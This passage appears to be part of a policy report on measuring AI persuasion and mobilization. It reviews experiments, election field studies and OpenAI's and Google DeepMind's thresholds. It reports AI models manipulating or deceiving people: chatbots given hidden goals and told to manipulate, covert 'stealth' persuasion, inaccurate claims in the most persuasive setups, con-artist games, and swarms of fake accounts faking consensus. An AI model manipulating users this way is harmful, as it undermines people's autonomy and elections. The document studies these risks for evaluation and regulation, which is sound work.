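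The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest on what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it was given about the participant.

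| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

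These results pose a problem for a trigger based on training compute. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all in the same way, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that commercial developers had trained in their own ways. Two versions of one model differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

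The reply-picking software also made a small model much more persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is far below the EU's compute threshold. With the software, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the software was itself a large model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the participant's opinion. An evaluator who tested the small model without the software would miss a third of the effect.

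Personalization added surprisingly little, given the public concern about messages tailored to each voter. The researchers tried giving models the participant's own explanation of their view and training models on data about age, gender and party, but none of the methods added more than 1 point. Other researchers have found larger gains from tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they define personalization differently.

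Findings also differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' British study was much larger than most earlier work, so it could detect differences that a smaller study would miss.

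Instructing the AI system to provide facts worked better than several techniques borrowed from human campaigning. The effect was 10.6 points with this instruction and 8.3 points with a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences, did worse than the plain request.

Factual instructions don't make every model more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instructions in the United States and found no overall gain. For GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 17 percentage points with a plain request to 13 with the factual instructions. A regulator therefore can't expect one prescribed set of instructions to show how persuasive each model can be, and testers need to try several.

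Combining all the favourable conditions in the British study gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the combined effect was 26.1 points. A provider that tests a model with a simple instruction may therefore report half the effect a determined campaign could achieve.

The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent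 on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the change in opinions. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. A trigger that covers only deception could therefore miss much of a system's capacity to shape opinion.

### Elections, advertisements and human persuaders

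Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the design in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the model to remain respectful and factual, and to adapt its arguments to each participant's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

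Scientific American explains that participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also measured voting intentions, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the American conversations lasted about six minutes and shifted support by nearly 4 points. On the Massachusetts ballot measure, the shift was nearly 15 points.

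The topic made almost a fourfold difference. Most Americans had known of Trump for years, but presumably few had thought much about psychedelics. A provider that wants a low score could test its model on famous politicians, and a regulator who wants a high one could choose an obscure ballot measure. To prevent this, the trigger could require testing on issues drawn at random from a long public list, like the 707 in the British study.

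Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made some people wary and led others to play along. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting participants' misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. An experiment that introduces a chatbot as a neutral research tool may therefore overstate the influence the same chatbot would have under a party's logo.

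Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of advertisements from earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment, with 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Four chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, and raised the share of people who agreed by an average of 20.3 percentage points compared with a control group. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots also did better than video on the minimum wage, but that comparison used an adjusted figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page.

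Part of the chatbots' lead may come from the extra time people spent with them, since a typical conversation had seven turns. Chen and colleagues also used a different unit from the other studies. They counted how many people supported a policy at all, so someone who went from neutral to mild support counted as a new supporter. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same person might have moved by only 10 or 20 points. A law that sets its threshold in "points" therefore has to define whether they measure the share of people who support a policy or movement on an opinion scale.

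*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured AI persuasion against that of human persuaders. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group had a non-political chat with an AI.

| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
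| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics. They took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. A provider can therefore change a service's persuasive effect by almost a third without changing the model, so evaluators should test both the model and the service as people use it.

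Comparing systems with human persuaders could also make thresholds easier to compare across topics. An effect of 7 points may be large on one topic and small on another, but "more persuasive than a professional canvasser" means about the same on both, because the canvasser faces the same topic and the same kind of audience. However, canvassers are expensive, at £140 an hour in this study, and a few of them may not be typical of the profession.

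### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Political persuasion studies mostly count any change of opinion, however the model achieves it. A 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measures separately how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their minds. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each country (the UK, the United States and India).

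The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. In the first, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the second, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't ask it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive or invent information. The control group read one-sided arguments on cards that they turned over on a screen. The experiment therefore measured how much more persuasive the conversations were than ordinary one-sided reading.

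Another language model then searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. Yet in these experiments, the two versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

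Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. The model may have appealed to fear more often when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

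The study found no difference between the two versions, but it may have missed a small one. Each version had roughly 1,100 participants per topic area, enough by the formula above to detect a difference of about 3 points between average ratings. The researchers analysed yes-or-no outcomes, which usually need even larger groups. The study is good evidence that counting cues can't replace testing for an effect, but it doesn't prove that manipulation adds nothing.

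Participants also had opportunities to act. In the public policy experiments, they could anonymously sign a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the model had supported. They could also donate part or all of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaigning organisation, which they later learned was fictitious. In the finance experiments, they could invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could spend a bonus on a trial of a dietary supplement.

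Both versions of the chatbot produced more petition signatures than the cards, but no significant difference in donations. In finance, both led more people to put their bonus into the strategy. The model did worst in health, where the version not asked to manipulate strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. The health cards carried supposed reviews from focus groups and were unusually convincing, so the control group again explains part of the result. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health.

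The petition always matched a participant's final view, so people signed for the model's side only if they agreed with it and were willing to act. The measure therefore can't show whether the model recruited people who already agreed or changed the minds of people who didn't. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured attitude change separately from signing and found no correlation between how far a chatbot setup changed attitudes and how many people signed.

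The results in India differed from those in the UK and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay in the public policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. The British and American results were much more alike. A provider that tests only in the UK would have little basis for predicting the effect in India, so a regulator should want at least some participants from its own country.

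*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) adds that Google DeepMind builds on this method when it tests models against its critical capability level for manipulation. The company has published the materials for other researchers. The tests cover only text so far, so they don't measure how much voice or video might add to a model's persuasiveness.

### Months later and in everyday use

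In most experiments, researchers ask the final question within minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the researchers followed up after five to ten months. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

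Long delays make a test much more expensive because smaller effects take more people to detect. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 12.9 points takes about 60 people per group, while detecting 1.9 points takes about 2,700, and researchers have to recruit extra people because some won't answer a second invitation. The delay to test depends on the danger. A shift that lasts a week is enough to change a vote if the conversation happens just before election day, but a slow change in a country's political attitudes would require lasting effects or repeated conversations that renew them.

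Paid volunteers also have a reason to keep talking about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion without that reason. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had had little effect.

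This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate how much a biased general assistant would change opinions in ordinary use. People may seldom raise a particular policy with a chatbot, which leaves it few chances to influence their views on it. But the experiment only covered a chatbot that waited for the subject to come up. A campaign tool can contact voters and start the conversation, and users may spend many more hours with a companion app. The sample was also too small to rule out a shift of a point or so, which could still matter for a service with tens of millions of users.

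The laboratory result is still useful for a trigger based on capacity, because it shows what the system can do once somebody has an audience.

### Cheaper tests and what they can replace

Experiments with thousands of people take months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Soon after Chen and colleagues started their first experiment, a new generation of models came out, so they ran a second experiment to include it. Quicker tests can provide some evidence in the meantime.

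Automated judges, such as the model that counted cues for Google DeepMind, can replace most human reading of transcripts once they have been checked. Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge with 5,401 human annotations of cues in 499 replies, and with further expert ratings. They used it only on public policy because they had not validated it on finance or health. Such a judge measures propensity, so it can support a rule against manipulative behaviour, but it can't estimate how many people the behaviour influences.

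Software can also count the factual claims in a conversation. In the comparison with human persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 conditions, so the count is a promising way to choose which setups to test on people first. It would be a poor legal threshold, since an encyclopedia-like answer would score highly and a provider could lower the count by making replies shorter. The count also does not work for measuring how well a system gets people to act. In the petition experiments, instructions to provide information were among the best at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting signatures.

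Another option is to train a model to predict changes of opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their reply-picking software. The software made open models more persuasive, which shows that the predictor had learned something about what persuades people. It added only 0.6 points on average to models that commercial developers had already refined, so the predictor might not distinguish well between the strongest models. Sharing such a predictor is also dangerous, because anyone who has it can use it to make a chatbot more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the 2026 experiments partly for this reason.

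Simulated users are language models that play the part of volunteers. They let developers run thousands of long conversations overnight, including on subjects too harmful to test on people. But Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behave differently. Simulated users are useful for checking whether a new version of a system manipulates more than the last one, but their "changes of mind" are not a reliable estimate of how real people would respond.

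Other tests check only whether a model attempts persuasion when asked. FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval does this on topics ranging from harmless preferences to terrorist recruitment. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini's rate also depended on how long the testers let it reason. It was about 90 percent with brief reasoning and about 25 percent with lengthy reasoning.

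An attempt test can serve as a check of safeguards, and it is quick enough to repeat for every release. But it doesn't measure capacity, because a model that refuses may be highly persuasive once somebody removes its safeguards. It is also not much help with ordinary politics. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots never refused to argue the assigned position, so an attempt test would have given all four models the same score, even though some were more persuasive than others.

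## Measuring whether a system gets people to act together

A system can mobilize people without changing their minds, so a regulator needs separate tests for mobilization. These tests are harder to design than persuasion experiments because whether people act together also depends on how they respond to one another.

### Opinions and acts

Opinion and action can move in opposite directions. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 US midterm elections, which tested messages about the two parties' joint oversight of the election. The messages raised trust in the process by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote.

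The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most direct test of whether AI can get people to act. British adults chatted for about seven minutes with a model that tried, without saying so, to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To count as signing, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

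The model changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. A mobilization test therefore needs many participants who already support the cause, whom researchers try to avoid in persuasion experiments.

The choice of instructions mattered less for petition signing than for attitudes. Telling the model to help people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The weakest strategy, giving facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2. A standard set of instructions might therefore work better in a mobilization test than in a persuasion test, at least for petitions.

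The evidence is weaker for actions that take more effort than signing a petition. In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the campaign by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive model averaged only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when one petition, on child poverty, was excluded.

AI has also done well at raising small donations. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI-written donation appeals outperformed human ones,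 but it also studied an act that requires little of people.

The results on voting are less clear. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 referendums, and found no clear effect on whether participants said they had voted. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that a similar tool increased people's intention to vote. Both tools were meant to inform people, so the results are weak evidence of how a model instructed to get people to vote would affect turnout.

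### Granovetter's crowd

A researcher can add up the signatures on a petition. Joining a strike or a riot is different because the risk to each person falls as more people take part. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a "threshold", the number of others who must join before that person will. This term is unrelated to a legal threshold.

Suppose 100 people are in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join once 1 other person has, one once 2 have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed 1 other rioter is replaced by someone who needs 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would probably blame radicals for the riot and a lone troublemaker for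 the broken window.

The general rule is

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of people who have joined by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose personal threshold is $x$ or lower. The crowd stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Small differences can matter just as much in less artificial crowds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about 6 of them riot when the standard deviation is 12.2, and nearly all of them riot when it is 12.3.

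Suppose an AI system talks to the second crowd and lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1. All 100 people now riot, although the average threshold has fallen by only 0.01. In another crowd, everyone will act only after 50 others have. The system lowers every threshold there to 20, so the average falls by 30, but nobody acts because no one will go first. Mobilization therefore depends on the population as well as the system, and no single score can describe a system's mobilization capacity in every population.

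The model can't forecast a real protest, because it assumes people can see how many others have joined and because nobody can measure personal thresholds in advance. But it gives a regulator a reason to look at features that show people what others are doing, such as a count of those who plan to attend.

### A message to 61 million Facebook users

Facebook tested such a function on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, assigned adult users at random to three groups:

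- about 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had;
- about 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures;
- about 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people whose message included their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no measurable effect, even though it showed how many users had voted.

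A person was also 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who received the message with faces. The researchers identified close friends by how often they interacted with the user on the site, and users had about ten on average. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population, but it left out users whom the researchers couldn't match to a voting record.

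These estimates are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, partly because the control group, which saw no message, was so small. The direct effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, and the effect through close friends was barely statistically significant.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They estimated 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends, although the direct effect was clear only after they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. A banner at the top of the page spread its effect to close friends, but stories about friends' voting further down did not. With five close friends per person on their stricter definition, the number of indirect votes for each direct one was

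$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{0.24} \approx 2$$

In 2010 the corresponding figure was nearly 5. Such spillovers also occur offline. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites a face-to-face experiment in which 60 percent of the effect of canvassing one voter passed to the other voter in the household.

Neither Facebook experiment involved a chatbot, but together they show why testing a system on isolated volunteers can miss most of its effect. They also show how hard it is to test a system's effect on turnout before release. If turnout is near 50 percent, detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points takes about 258,000 people per group, according to the sample-size formula used for persuasion experiments. Detecting a 12.8-point difference in a petition test takes at most about 240 people per group.

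### What Chinese censors removed

China's trigger treats social mobilization as a separate ground for review, and research on Chinese censorship suggests that officials made a similar distinction years earlier. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared.

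The researchers found 87 surges of posts and identified the event behind each one. An event had "collective action potential" if it involved an offline protest or crowd, people who had organised such action before, or nationalist feeling that had led to it before. During surges about these events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policy and 4 points lower during surges about other news. Censors were no more likely to remove a post because it harshly criticised the state, and they also removed posts that supported the government if they concerned a protest.

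Some of the events had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy iodised salt because of a false rumour that it protects against radiation, and censors removed many of the related posts. They also removed local posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported too.

King and colleagues think that censors judge the event a post is about and don't try to work out whether each post could mobilize people. Two coders using the researchers' rules agreed on the category of 86 of the 87 events, whereas King and colleagues expected much less agreement on individual posts. A regulator could also assess events instead of individual posts, because it is much easier to establish that people are using a service to discuss a planned march than to predict which message will persuade people to attend.

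Later work has weakened the claim that criticism makes no difference. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the sampled posts coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors would naturally leave up criticism that the government had requested. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they concluded that the thesis should be stated more cautiously. The theory also doesn't explain every decision, since censors have removed posts that posed no danger of collective action and left up others that clearly did.

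Deletions show what officials feared, and the protest they feared might never have happened. The study supports treating mobilization separately from opinion, but it can't validate a measure of mobilization.

### Campaign bots and AI swarms

AI systems already contact voters for campaigns. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a virtual assistant texted voters whom the organisers had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about one of the candidates, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that Convos, which helped create the assistant, worked with 10 campaigns last year and wants to work with more than 100 this year.

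Another company, Vector Political, told WNYC that it had sent 2.5 million texts this year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. About 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are the company's own and count conversations, not votes. A bot that texts first has more chances to raise its topic than the secretly persuasive chatbot had in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In that study, 40 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, although the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics.

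Researchers are more worried about groups of AI agents that pose as people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that such agents could infiltrate communities and fake consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm from an ordinary network of automated accounts. The agents in a swarm keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to responses, and pursue a common goal with some independence. At the highest of four capability levels, they also revise their intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

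This definition of a swarm excludes accounts that a person runs by hand with AI's help. A trigger should probably cover both swarms and these accounts, because readers of 1,000 fake accounts see the same posts whether or not a human approves each one.

In Granovetter's second crowd, one fake participant could set off a riot. The first person breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. If a fake account convinces the crowd that a second person has joined, the two people with a threshold of 2 join in, and eventually all 100 do. It is still conjecture that AI swarms can do this to real crowds. People may not believe the accounts, the social network may remove them, and signing a petition alone at home is poor evidence of willingness to join a march.

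So far, simulations have filled part of this gap. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled influence campaigns at scale. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) models an election with AI agents in place of voters. Each agent starts with a political stance and a tendency to vote, sees one of several messages modelled on the Facebook experiment, and then votes or abstains. As with simulated users in persuasion tests, these agents may not respond as real people would. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested appeals for environmentally friendly behaviour and found that their effectiveness differed between simulated and real people.

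### Indicators of mobilization

A regulator could use four indicators, each with a part that testers can measure before release and a part that appears only in use.

| Indicator | Before release | Only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a real act | Extra signatures or donations compared with a neutral chat | Effect on election turnout or attendance at a protest |
| Ability to contact third parties | Access to contact lists, bulk messaging, and the maximum number of messages per hour | How many people receive the messages and reply |
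| Coordination of many accounts | How many accounts one operator can run on a closed test network, and whether they share information and adapt | Whether real users follow the accounts and social networks detect them |
| Speed | Time needed to contact a given number of people | How quickly participation grows |

Some of these quantities can be combined into a rough estimate of the extra acts $A$ that a system causes:

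$$A = N \times q \times b \times (1 + m)$$

$N$ is the number of people contacted, $q$ the share who engage, $b$ the increase in the probability that each of them acts, and $m$ the number of further acts through friends for each direct act. Suppose a tool texts a million supporters of a cause, 5 percent reply, and the conversation raises their probability of signing a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The tool then produces 6,400 extra signatures if none spread through friends. The total is 19,200 if signatures spread as votes did on Facebook in 2012, and about 36,000 with the 2010 figures. Tests of the system can establish the maximum $N$ and give an estimate of $b$, but $q$ and $m$ depend on the population.

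Conversion is the best thing to test by experiment before release, provided that testers count completed acts. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, showing users pictures of friends raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points but voting by 0.39, so a test based on clicks would have overstated the effect about fivefold. After release, researchers can check turnout against public voting records without exposing whether or how each user voted. *Yahtzee* describes a procedure for this that matches people in groups and keeps them anonymous.

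Testers don't need volunteers to check whether a system can contact third parties. They can check directly whether it can start a conversation, read a user's address book or message people who have never used it. Messages between friends deserve particular attention. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* studied Outvote, an app for texting friends to urge them to vote, around the 2018 US midterm elections. An AI assistant that writes and sends such texts for its users could do so efficiently while retaining the influence of a friend.

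Testers could measure coordination by giving the system a set of accounts on a closed copy of a social network and a goal, such as recruiting people to attend a fictitious meeting. They could then check whether the system keeps each account's identity consistent, divides the work among the accounts and responds when another account challenges them. Once the system is in use, the AI provider and the social network each hold part of the evidence, as they do for reach, so a regulator would need the power to get data from both.

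How fast people mobilize depends on the channel as well as the AI. Wang, Madnick and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Media Usage Selection on Social Mobilization Speed*, studied recruitment for an online competition. More people used email to recruit others, but recruitment through Facebook was faster. Fast growth leaves little time for a review. If 100 people have joined a protest and the number doubles every six hours, more than 100,000 will have joined after 60 hours. China's 2018 regulations give a provider 30 working days to report marked growth in users, so a regulator concerned about rapid mobilization has to examine bulk messaging and account coordination before the system is released.

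## Turning test results into a line: what AI developers do

A persuasion or mobilization test produces a score, and someone has to decide what score should trigger action. The EU's code leaves that decision to the providers, and China's rules don't require a score. The closest precedents are therefore the limits AI developers have set for their own models. OpenAI introduced four levels of persuasion in 2023 and dropped them in 2025, the same year Google DeepMind added a level for manipulation.

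### OpenAI's four levels

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) rated models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including persuasion. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation, whereas a model can produce any persuasive content it is capable of at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined most levels of the persuasion scale by the human effort that a model could replace.

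| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a chat with a random person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
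| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help someone control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would further develop only models that rated high or lower. It also planned to fine-tune versions for misuse and test them without safeguards.

OpenAI called its levels speculative, and "high" is especially hard to apply because nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. Such a person's influence also comes from fame, allies and years of work, which a test of messages can't measure.

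OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on a model called o1, describes four tests:

1. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters scored replies by o1 and by forum users from 1 to 5. A reply by o1 beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI would have regarded more than 95 percent as clearly superhuman.
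2. People saw two short political messages by different models and chose the more persuasive one. Without safeguards, o1 won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with the older GPT-4o. With safeguards, it refused to write the messages.
3. In a game called MakeMePay, o1 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. With safeguards, o1 got a payment in 27 percent of 1,000 conversations, but only 4 percent of the money.
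4. In MakeMeSay, o1 tried to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without becoming suspicious. It did about 20 percent better than GPT-4o did in the same role.

OpenAI rated o1 medium. None of these tests measured whether anyone changed their mind, because the raters only judged how persuasive a text seemed, and the target in both games was another AI model. The system card also doesn't give a score at which medium becomes high. The 95 percent mark comes closest, but swaying a country would take far more than writing better replies than most forum users.

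By February 2025 only the two games were left. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model got a payment in 57 percent of conversations, often by asking for just $2 or $3, and won the secret-word game 72 percent of the time. The payment rate was about twice that of o1, although OpenAI may have updated the GPT-4o model that played the victim. OpenAI still rated the model medium, a level so wide that scores can rise a lot without any consequence.

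OpenAI added that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalize and distribute the content. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which neither game tests.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the 2023 version. Under it, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of the challenges it poses need society-wide solutions.

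According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Whether a developer's line covers political influence depends largely on how the developer defines severity. A model that swung a national election might cause no deaths and no measurable economic damage, so a definition based on deaths and dollars would probably exclude it. Lawmakers don't have to accept that definition. The EU's concept of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

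Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given the models' growing persuasive power. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that it ignored people who are easier to influence, such as children. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their frameworks just as their systems came closer to posing it.

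An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion because it is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. The large experiments published since then have weakened his point about testing, but his point about ambiguity still holds because the same persuasive ability can serve a health campaign or a fraud.

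In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he argued that no society could cope with a model at OpenAI's critical level, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. His argument seems right, because OpenAI's alternative measures suit the medium level, where its models already were, but the 2023 framework was also meant to give warning of the high and critical levels.

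### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has since begun covering manipulation in its documents again because of new laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk.

The document describes three tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers manipulation in a short paragraph with no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

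This seems to conflict with the code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation. The published document is a summary, and outsiders can't tell whether the full version that the EU's AI Office receives contains these tiers.

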